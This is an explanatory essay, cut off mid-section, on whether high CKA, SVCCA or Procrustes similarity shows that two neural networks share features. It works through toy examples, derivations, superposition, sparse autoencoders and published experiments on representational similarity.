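# Whether high CKA or Procrustes similarity means that two neural networks share features

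## What it means for two networks to share features

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody specifies what the neurons in the middle layers should respond to, so two networks that perform equally well may work differently inside.

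To test whether two networks share features, researchers often run both on the same inputs and compute one similarity score from the activations, usually with centered kernel alignment (CKA), SVCCA or orthogonal Procrustes distance. They commonly interpret high similarity to mean that the networks learned the same features. People also use this interpretation to support the platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that capable networks converge on one representation of the world. Whether high similarity justifies the interpretation depends on what "the same features" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different things.

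### The activation matrix and the pairing problem

Every comparison starts from the representations of the layers being compared. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a layer's representation as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, so it is a point in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. Each column holds one neuron's response to every input, which is that neuron's tuning.

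The order of the columns is arbitrary. If two neurons in a middle layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function. When two networks start training from different random weights, neuron 17 in one is therefore no more likely to match neuron 17 in the other than to match neuron 300. A column-by-column comparison could find almost nothing in common between two networks that differ only in how their neurons are numbered.

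So the neurons need to be paired first. Permutation matching correlates every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The number of possible pairings is huge, but standard algorithms find the best one efficiently, as Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance*. Merging separately trained models involves the same problem with weights instead of activations, and *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) reviews methods that reorder one model's neurons to fit the other's.

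### Three senses of "the same features"

Suppose the world contains four objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Network A has one neuron for shape (1 for squares, −1 for circles) and one for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue). Network B also has two neurons, but each mixes shape and colour.

| Object | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
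| Red square | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Red circle | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Blue square | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

If sharing features means sharing **neuron tuning**, A and B do not share them. No neuron in B tracks shape alone or colour alone. B's first neuron separates red squares from blue circles and outputs zero for everything else.

If sharing features means sharing **latent features**, variables that a network encodes along some direction in activation space, then A and B share both shape and colour. In B, shape is the first neuron minus the second, divided by √2, and colour is their sum divided by √2. B's activations are A's rotated by 45 degrees, so in both networks the four objects sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 2.

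The remaining sense concerns **input properties**, the aspects of the input that a network responds to and that its output depends on. Networks can match in another sense and still differ in this one. Suppose A is given later layers that use only shape, and B is given later layers that use only colour. Both networks still encode the same two latent features, but repainting a red square blue changes only B's output. Or suppose A is split into two one-neuron networks, one with the shape neuron and the other with the colour neuron, and both are tested only on red squares and blue circles. Their activations match entry for entry, so their tuning is identical on those inputs. Yet one responds to shape and the other to colour, which only a test with a red circle or a blue square would reveal.

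This happens in trained networks too. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures in which a single pixel indicated the category. The networks learned to classify by the pixel and failed on pictures without it.

Specialists use "feature" in more than one of these senses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe features as interpretable properties of the input that the model computes, which refers to both the input and the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They had the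 last definition in mind when writing, but conceded that it is slightly circular.

### More features than neurons

Networks A and B have as many neurons as latent features. Real networks probably have far fewer neurons than features. The leading explanation for how they represent so many features is superposition, in which a network encodes features along overlapping directions. This works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks that had only two dimensions for representing five features. When the features were often active, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

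*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) writes a network's activations as $y = Az$, where $z$ lists the values of the latent features, $y$ lists the activations of the neurons, and the matrix $A$ has more columns than rows. Two networks can have the same $z$ but different $A$, which means they represent the same features but arrange them differently across their neurons. Most of these neurons respond to several unrelated features.

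Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover something like $z$ from $y$. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a long list of candidates. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a longer vector of non-negative feature strengths, $z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, most of which are zero. A decoder rebuilds the activations as $\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$, and training reduces the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one candidate feature.

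An SAE does not give a definitive list of a network's features, so comparing two networks' lists is not enough to establish which features they share. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 candidate features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and only 30% of the features appeared across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement in the older and smaller GPT-2, where on average about 75% of one SAE's features reappeared in another. The features that did not reappear still lay in a region of activation space that the SAEs had in common, which suggests that each SAE had divided the same region differently. Some interpretable features also have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026)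 notes.

### What permutation matching misses

Permutation matching tests whether individual neurons share tuning, so its score can be low even when the latent features are the same. For networks A and B, the best pairing gives a correlation of 0.71 per neuron, although each network contains everything the other does. The correlation is lower when neurons mix more features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that if one network gives each feature its own neuron and the other blends three features equally in each neuron, the best correlation is $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58. With $n$ features per neuron, it is $1/\sqrt{n}$.

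Neurons can correlate weakly across two networks even when both networks mix features to the same degree. If one network groups its features as (1,2), (3,4) and so on, and the other groups them as (2,3), (4,5) and so on, a neuron in one shares at most one feature with any neuron in the other. With equal weights, their correlation cannot exceed 0.5. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks from different random starts on 64 sparse features and found that the groupings differed by about this much. For the features that both networks had learned, almost every neuron correlated at less than 0.5 with its best match in the other network.

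The classic experiment on full-sized networks is older. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier modelled on AlexNet, identical except for their random starting weights. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The authors correlated the neurons of one network with those of another over the whole ImageNet validation set, counting each convolutional filter (a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image) as one neuron. Some neurons had near-perfect counterparts. Many had none:

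| Layer | Neurons with no counterpart above 0.5 correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

The networks may have learned mostly different things in the fourth layer, but Li and colleagues considered another possibility, that the networks represent the same things with different numbers of neurons. If one network uses six neurons to cover the variation in human faces and the other uses five, a forced one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth neuron with an unrelated partner. So they dropped the one-to-one rule and predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that kept the number of contributors small. About five contributors per neuron were enough for a reasonably good prediction in the first layer, and two or three were enough in the second.

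They concluded that different networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but divide them among neurons differently, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) still cites the paper for that finding. The evidence for it comes from the early layers. In layers three to five, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the authors said they did not yet understand why. The 92% could therefore reflect a rotation, superposition, or different features.

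### Comparing distances instead

A debate in the philosophy of mind led to a way to avoid the pairing problem. In 1989 Paul Churchland argued that a brain represents a thing by a pattern of activity across its neurons, or a position in a state space, and that nearby positions have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that this gives no way to compare two people, because positions are comparable only within the same space, the same space requires the same dimensions, and no two brains have the same neurons.

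Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), a conference paper with a fuller version published in 2000, proposed comparing networks by the distances between their activations rather than by their individual dimensions. The method measures the distance between every pair of stimuli in each network's activation space, using the same stimuli for both, then correlates the two lists of distances. The networks can have different numbers of neurons, and rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling either space doesn't change the result.

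They tried it on small networks that sorted 627 light-spectrum readings into five colours. Distance correlations were above 0.87 between networks that had the same input format but different random starting weights. Across three input formats, the correlations stayed above 0.8, which is less striking because two of those formats were almost perfectly correlated before any training. In a second experiment, the number of middle-layer neurons ranged from three to ten, and the correlation between networks of different sizes was still about 0.93. A fourth format, which simply numbered the samples, had almost nothing in common with the others as input. Networks trained on it correlated less well with the rest, and in the second experiment the correlation fell to about 0.3, which they attributed to shorter training.

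Churchland took the method as a decisive answer, but Fodor and Lepore (1999) argued in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that it answered a different question. The axes of a neural space are neurons, whereas the axes of a space of meanings are properties such as hardness or weight, so similarity in one does not guarantee similarity in the other. Suppose two people agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their agreement on three dimensions does not settle whether they have similar concepts of a rock. Dujmović and colleagues give the example of two people who place dogs at the same position, but with unrelated meanings. One places dogs as small in size and medium in speed, the other as small in usefulness and medium in furriness.

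This objection applies directly to networks, whether or not one accepts Fodor and Lepore's wider views on meaning. According to the objection, two networks can have matching distances without those distances being about the same things.

The method spread anyway, for practical reasons. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) brought the same idea to neuroscience, where nobody knows which unit of a computer model should correspond to which recorded cell or brain-scan voxel. Klabunde and colleagues trace the development of a further argument for ignoring the axes in machine learning. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, argued that a score should ignore any invertible linear transformation of a layer, since a linear layer directly after it could undo the transformation. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA, objected that such transformations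 affect training and that a score that ignores them all breaks down when neurons outnumber inputs. They chose instead to ignore rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

Khosla and Williams think that even this is too permissive. Most networks apply their nonlinear functions to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special, and they found that neurons in separately trained image networks match each other better than chance. A score that ignores rotation cannot detect this match. It treats A and B as identical, which is appropriate for comparing latent features but not the tuning of individual neurons.

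### From a high score to shared features

Papers often go from a similarity score to a claim about shared features in a single sentence. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) compared text embeddings (the vectors a model uses to represent a passage) from several commercial vendors, found CKA values between 0.595 and 0.881, and interpreted them as "substantial shared linear structure". It also summarises Kornblith and colleagues' CKA results as showing that networks with the same architecture but different random seeds learn similar intermediate features.

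A high CKA value means that two networks arrange the test inputs in similar ways, which follows almost directly from the definition of the score. Separate arguments are needed to show that the networks encode the same latent features, respond to the same properties of the input, or have similarly tuned neurons.

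## How CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance are computed

All of these scores start from two networks' activation matrices, $X$ and $Y$, for the same $n$ inputs in the same order. The networks can have different numbers of neurons. The first step is to centre the matrices by subtracting each column's mean, so that every neuron's activation averages zero over the inputs. This removes constant offsets, which don't distinguish one input from another.

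The example of red and blue squares and circles is small enough to work through by hand. Network A has a shape neuron and a colour neuron, each with a value of 1 or −1. Network C has the same two neurons, but its colour neuron has a value of 0.5 or −0.5. Both networks encode the same latent features, but colour is half as strong in C.

### Linear CKA

Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

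where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is the inner product of one neuron's responses in the second network with one neuron's responses in the first. For centred data this is their covariance, up to a constant factor. The numerator therefore adds up the squared covariances of every possible pair of neurons across the two networks, which is why nobody has to decide which neuron corresponds to which.

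Although the formula compares neurons, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that it also compares inputs. The Gram matrix $XX^\top$ lists the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs. Multiplying two Gram matrices entry by entry and adding up the products gives

$$\sum_{i,j}(XX^\top)_{ij}(YY^\top)_{ij}=\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XX^\top Y)=\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$$

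The first equality holds because Gram matrices are symmetric, and the second because moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change its trace. Setting $Y=X$ gives $\|XX^\top\|_F=\|X^\top X\|_F$. CKA is therefore the inner product of the two Gram matrices divided by the product of their Frobenius norms, which is the cosine of the angle between them when each is treated as a list of $n^2$ numbers. CKA equals 1 only if one Gram matrix is a multiple of the other, and 0 only if no neuron in one network covaries with any neuron in the other.

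For A and C, $Y^\top X$ has 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 20. The denominator is $\sqrt{32}\times\sqrt{17}$, about 23.3, so CKA is 0.86.

Statisticians had used linear CKA for decades under other names, including the RV coefficient and Tucker's congruence coefficient. It tends to be too high when there are few inputs and many neurons, and Klabunde and colleagues cite recent work that recommends a debiased version in that case.

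### Kernel CKA and RSA

Kernel CKA replaces the inner product with some other measure of how similar two inputs' activations are. If $K$ and $L$ are the resulting similarity tables for the two networks, and $H$ is the matrix that subtracts means, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

A common choice is the RBF kernel, $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which falls towards zero as two inputs move apart. A small $\sigma$ emphasises close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. They used the linear kernel by default because it gave similar results to the RBF kernel in most of their experiments.

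Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also compares two tables of pairwise similarities or distances. It counts each pair of inputs once and correlates the entries of the two tables. Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally filled the tables using Pearson correlation between activation patterns and compared them using rank correlation, but researchers have since used many other combinations. When the tables contain inner products and are compared by Pearson correlation, RSA is very close to linear CKA. *Contravariance Theory* shows that both are then cosines between adjusted Gram matrices. CKA centres the matrix and keeps every entry, whereas RSA drops the diagonal and subtracts the mean of the remaining entries.

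These choices affect the result. RSA with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation gives 0.65 for A and C.

### Procrustes distance

Orthogonal Procrustes distance compares the activations directly, after rotating or reflecting one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F$$

If one network has fewer neurons, columns of zeros make up the difference. Expanding the square gives

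$$\|XQ-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XQ)$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$, so the best rotation is the one that makes $\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XQ)$ as large as possible. A singular value decomposition finds it without any search. This decomposition writes $X^\top Y$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations or reflections and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$ Substituting it in turns the trace into $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\,U^\top QV)$. Since $U^\top QV$ is itself a rotation or reflection, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace cannot exceed the sum of the singular values. Choosing $Q=UV^\top$ reaches that limit, so

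$$d(X,Y)^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\sum_i s_i$$

This distance is 0 for a perfect match and has no fixed upper limit, because it grows with the size of the activations. Dividing by the norms gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

Klabunde and colleagues list this form as normalised Bures similarity. For A and C, the best rotation is the identity. The singular values are 4 and 2, the distance is 1, and the similarity is $6/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.95.

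Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. Procrustes distance is therefore safer to use for clustering networks or arranging them on a map.

### SVCCA

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) presented a fast way to compare layers and networks, and used it to track representations during training. Layers near the input settled into their final form before later ones.

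SVCCA first uses a singular value decomposition of each activation matrix to find the directions along which the activations vary most. It keeps just enough of these directions to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, on the assumption that the rest are mostly noise.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then compares what is left. It finds a weighted sum of the first network's columns and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. CCA then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as the smaller representation has dimensions. SVCCA is the mean of these correlations.

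To compute the canonical correlations, SVCCA replaces each trimmed matrix with an orthonormal basis for its columns, $Q_X$ or $Q_Y$, and takes the singular values of $Q_Y^\top Q_X$. This replacement discards the strength of each direction, so the weakest direction kept after trimming counts as much as the strongest. This is the main difference from CKA. For representations with the same number of dimensions, Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared canonical correlation is exactly the CKA of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$.

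C's colour neuron carries 20% of C's variance, far too much for SVCCA's SVD step to discard. Shape and colour in A correlate perfectly with shape and colour in C, so SVCCA gives the two networks a score of 1.

### Which changes leave the scores alone

| Score | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | No effect | No effect | Changes it | 0.86 |
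| RSA (Euclidean distance, Pearson) | No effect | No effect | Changes it | 0.65 |
| Procrustes distance | No effect | Changes it | Changes it | Distance of 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | No effect | No effect | Changes it | 0.95 |
| SVCCA | No effect | No effect | Can change it | 1 |
| CCA without the variance cut | No effect | No effect | No effect | 1 |

Published descriptions disagree about two of these rows. Raghu and colleagues described SVCCA as invariant to affine transformations (any linear map plus a shift). That is true of CCA, but SVCCA first drops low-variance directions, and stretching one of them can raise it above the cutoff and change which directions CCA compares. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) makes the same point. For RSA, *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) lists rotation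 as having no effect, while Klabunde and colleagues say that it depends on the similarity function. Pearson correlation between activation patterns, the original choice, can change under rotation because it subtracts each pattern's mean over neurons, and that mean changes when the axes rotate. Euclidean distance between patterns stays the same.

CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance can change when a representation is bent, because all three depend on straight-line geometry in activation space. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino give the example of a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up, which these measures treat as very different even though distances along the surface are identical.

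### The argument against ignoring every linear map

Kornblith and colleagues objected to similarity scores that are unchanged by every invertible linear map. They proved that such a score is useless once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples.

Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ are both $n\times p$ with $p\ge n$, and that in each of them the activation vectors for the $n$ inputs are linearly independent. Add rows to $X$ that fill in the missing directions, which produces an invertible $p\times p$ matrix $X'$. Do the same to $Y$ to get $Y'$. The matrix $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible, and $XA=Y$. A score $s$ that no invertible linear map can change must then satisfy

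$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$$

for any third representation $Z$. Setting $Z=X$ shows that $Y$ matches $X$ as well as $X$ matches itself, whatever the two networks have learned.

Layers in image networks often have more neurons than there are images to test them on. A convolutional layer that applies 16 filters at each of 32 × 32 positions has 16,384 neurons if each filter at each position counts as a separate neuron. The test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has only 10,000 images.

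Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the strength of a direction matters even when there are plenty of inputs. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most, so stretching a representation changes what the next layer learns from it. Rotating the representation does not change this if the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction. They found that networks with different random starts have similar high-variance directions. A score that is unchanged by any invertible linear map cannot distinguish a match in those directions from a match in the directions with the least variance.

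### The layer-matching experiment

To compare the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. The copies averaged 89.4% accuracy. For each layer of one copy, the researchers looked for the most similar layer in another copy, and counted a success if the two were at the same depth. They left out the final output layer, so there were nine candidates and guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

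| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the denominator | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, best setting | 99.3% |

Linear CKA was almost always right, while the CCA-based scores performed near chance or worse. Changing SVCCA's variance threshold did not help. This result did much to make CKA the standard choice.

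The proof about wide layers does not fully explain why CCA did so badly, because the comparison used the 50,000 training images and even the widest layers had only about a third as many neurons. That was still enough neurons for CCA to find many correlations that mean little.

CKA lost its clear advantage in a second test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformer encoders, the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence, and compared them on 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the number of neurons in a layer. All of the scores matched layers much better than chance. Linear CKA was less accurate than plain CCA at three of the four points within each layer where they measured activations. After the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, linear CKA found the right layer 73.6% of the time and CCA with squared correlations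 95.2%. CKA's clear advantage is therefore specific to settings like the first experiment, which had very wide layers and relatively few inputs.

Layer matching is also a test of ranking. A score passes if it is higher for the fourth layers of two networks than for the fourth layer of one and the fifth layer of the other. This can happen even if the two fourth layers have many latent features that they do not share. Kornblith and colleagues' analysis suggests that the overlap can be limited. In the layer just before the output, which had 64 neurons, the part that two networks shared had only about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes.

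### How the scores weight what two networks share

CKA and Procrustes similarity both depend on the singular values $s_i$ of $Y^\top X$. The numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares, $\sum_i s_i^2$, and the numerator of Procrustes similarity is their sum, $\sum_i s_i$. For A and C, shape contributes 16 of the 20 in the CKA numerator and 4 of the 6 in the Procrustes numerator.

CKA's weighting is clearer in terms of each network's own directions of variation. If $\lambda_X^i$ is proportional to the variance along the $i$th direction in $X$, and $u_X^i$ is the unit-length pattern of responses to the inputs along it, then

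$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Mean squared CCA uses the same overlaps $\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2$ without the $\lambda$ weights, so it counts all directions equally. In CKA, a few directions with large $\lambda$ can determine most of the score.

*Contravariance Theory* includes a lemma showing that when linear CKA is close to 1, the scaled Procrustes error must be small, so Procrustes similarity must be high. This error is the difference that remains after the best rotation and rescaling. How close to 1 CKA must be depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose two networks share one direction that carries half of each network's variance, and the other half is spread evenly over 100 directions with no overlap between the networks. CKA is then 0.99, but Procrustes similarity is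 only 0.5. Two layers with thousands of neurons can therefore have a CKA of 0.99 and still differ substantially.

In trained networks, the two approaches usually agree more closely than that. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, measured how well rotation and rescaling could reconstruct one layer's activations from another's, then compared the results with standard similarity scores. CKA tracked reconstruction quality very closely ($R^2$ = 0.937), as did RSA (0.912). SVCCA tracked it less closely (0.650), probably because its variance cut discards information that the reconstruction can use. These figures come from simple fully connected image classifiers and may not carry over to other kinds of network.

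Because the scores emphasise different things, some researchers report several. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (Treny Ortega, 2026) compares ten models that turn scientific abstracts into vectors, using a bias-corrected CKA, Procrustes alignment and a rank correlation of distances. The models arranged whole disciplines similarly, but within a discipline and period, two models agreed on average on only about eight of the 25 papers closest to a given paper.

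### What a high score implies about decoding

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects these scores to whether the same simple readout tasks can be done equally well from both networks. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, $Xw$, chosen to approximate a target $z$, which is a list with one number per input, such as how red each object is.

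Suppose that the readout aims for a large inner product with the target but pays a penalty proportional to its squared weights. The best weights are then proportional to $X^\top z$, and the readout's output is proportional to $XX^\top z$, the Gram matrix times the target. The inner product of the two networks' outputs is proportional to

$$z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z$$

Averaging over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs gives $\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)$, the numerator of linear CKA. Normalising this gives CKA. If the penalty is on the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, the same procedure gives the mean squared canonical correlation.

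A high CKA therefore means that penalised linear readouts from the two networks produce similar outputs on these inputs, averaged over all such targets. The readouts may still disagree on a particular target, and most random targets do not correspond to anything a person would call a feature. Harvey and colleagues suggest testing specific hypotheses by comparing the relevant readouts directly, so someone interested in colour can compare the two networks' colour readouts.

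The penalty is also why A and C score 0.86 rather than 1. Without it, a readout recovers colour perfectly from both networks, but the weights for C have to be twice as large as those for A. The penalty therefore makes C's colour readout smaller than A's.

Procrustes distance supports a stronger conclusion, because Harvey and colleagues prove that a small distance between two suitably normalised representations guarantees a small average difference between their readouts. The reverse holds only if the difference between their Gram matrices is concentrated in a few dimensions.

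A small Procrustes distance also limits the disagreement on each individual readout. If $Q$ is the best rotation, any readout $w$ from the first network has a counterpart $Q^\top w$ in the second, and

$$\|Xw-YQ^\top w\|\le d(X,Y)\,\|w\|$$

A latent feature that the first network encodes strongly needs only small weights to read out, so a small distance means that the second network must encode nearly the same feature. A weakly encoded feature needs large weights, and the limit on the right can then be larger than the feature's own signal.

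## Rotated representations: equal scores, different neurons

If the Procrustes distance between two networks is zero, every linear readout of one has an exact counterpart in the other, but their individual neurons can still be quite different. Networks A and B, whose activations differ by a 45-degree rotation, get perfect scores on all three measures, yet no neuron in one has a close match in the other.

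With the four objects in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, colour is the list $a=(1,1,-1,-1)$ and shape is the list $b=(1,-1,1,-1)$. Network A has one neuron for colour and one for shape. Network B's two neurons have activations $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$.

| Neuron | Activations | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| A, $a$ | 1, 1, −1, −1 | Red against blue, whatever the shape |
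| A, $b$ | 1, −1, 1, −1 | Squares against circles, whatever the colour |
| B, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | Red squares against blue circles |
| B, $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 | Red circles against blue squares |

Every entry of $Y^\top X$ is 2.83 or −2.83, so the numerator of CKA is $4\times 8=32$. The denominator is $\sqrt{32}\times\sqrt{32}$, also 32, so CKA is 1. Both singular values of $Y^\top X$ are 4, so the squared Procrustes distance is $8+8-2(4+4)=0$. SVCCA keeps both directions in each network, because each carries half the variance, and both canonical correlations are 1. But the correlation between any neuron in A and any neuron in B is 0.71 or −0.71.

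Wider layers allow a much larger mismatch between individual neurons. If a rotation spreads each of 64 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance evenly over 64 new ones, no original neuron has a correlation above 0.125 with any new one, but CKA is still 1.

### Why the Gram matrix cannot fix the neurons

Multiplying the activation matrix $X$ by a rotation $Q$ replaces every neuron with a mixture of neurons, but it leaves the Gram matrix as it was:

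$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

A and B have the same Gram matrix, with 2 for each object paired with itself, −2 for the two pairs that differ in both colour and shape, and 0 for all other pairs. Any network with the neurons $\cos\theta\,a+\sin\theta\,b$ and $-\sin\theta\,a+\cos\theta\,b$ also has this matrix, whatever the angle $\theta$. A rotation of $n$ neurons has $n(n-1)/2$ free angles, which is 130,816 for a layer of 512 neurons.

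Conversely, two layers of the same width with the same Gram matrix must be rotations or reflections of each other. The Gram matrix therefore completely determines how the inputs are arranged relative to each other but contains no information about where the neuron axes lie.

### Extra assumptions that single out latent features

Even someone who has the activations themselves cannot find the latent features from means and covariances alone. Suppose that a layer's activations are $y=Mz$, where the latent features in $z$ are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. For any rotation $Q$,

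$$Mz=(MQ)(Q^\top z)$$

and the rotated features $Q^\top z$ are also uncorrelated, with the same mean and variance. "Colour and shape" fits the data exactly as well as "red square against blue circle, and red circle against blue square".

Choosing between them requires a further assumption. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the latent features are independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. Mixing independent features generally makes them look more Gaussian, so ICA can search for the directions that look least Gaussian. One test is the average fourth power of the activations, which is 3 for a Gaussian with a variance of 1. Along the direction $\cos\theta\,a+\sin\theta\,b$ it is $1+\sin^2 2\theta$. This equals 1 at colour and shape, where it is furthest from 3, and 2 at B's two neurons, where it is closest. ICA therefore selects colour and shape. B's neurons are uncorrelated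 but not independent, since whenever one is active the other is zero.

Assuming that features are sparse leads to the opposite choice. Each of B's neurons is zero for half of the objects, whereas A's neurons are never zero, so a method that looks for the sparsest description picks B's neurons as the features. Sparse autoencoders rely on this kind of assumption. We cannot tell which assumption is right from the four objects or from a similarity score.

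### What a rotation leaves unchanged

One reply is that none of this matters for latent features, because a rotation changes no linearly readable information. Replacing the readout $w$ with $Q^\top w$ gives the same output. The new weights have the same Euclidean norm as the old ones, so a readout trained with a penalty on that norm does equally well. The next layer of the network can adjust its weights in the same way and compute the same output.

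The reply also partly addresses the problem of identifying features. ICA finds colour and shape in both A and B because their point clouds differ only in orientation. A search for the sparsest directions would likewise give the same answer for both. If two representations match exactly up to rotation, any method that ignores the neuron axes will find the same features in both on those inputs, even if people disagree about what the latent features are.

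*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) starts with a two-layer network without nonlinear functions. Its output is $W_2W_1x$, which equals $(W_2Q^\top)(QW_1)x$ for any rotation $Q$. The middle layer's axes can therefore be rotated in any way without changing the network's behaviour.

Practical results in larger networks also support the reply. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) collects fourteen methods for relating networks whose activations look incompatible, using inputs that correspond across the networks as reference points. Many of these methods allow activations from one independently trained network to work in another without retraining, which would be hard to explain if the two networks had nothing in common beneath their different coordinates.

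### What a nonlinear function changes

Most networks are not linear. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. It acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on where the neuron axes are. Suppose that the activations of A and B pass through a ReLU:

| Object | A after ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
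| Red circle | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 |
| Blue square | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Blue circle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

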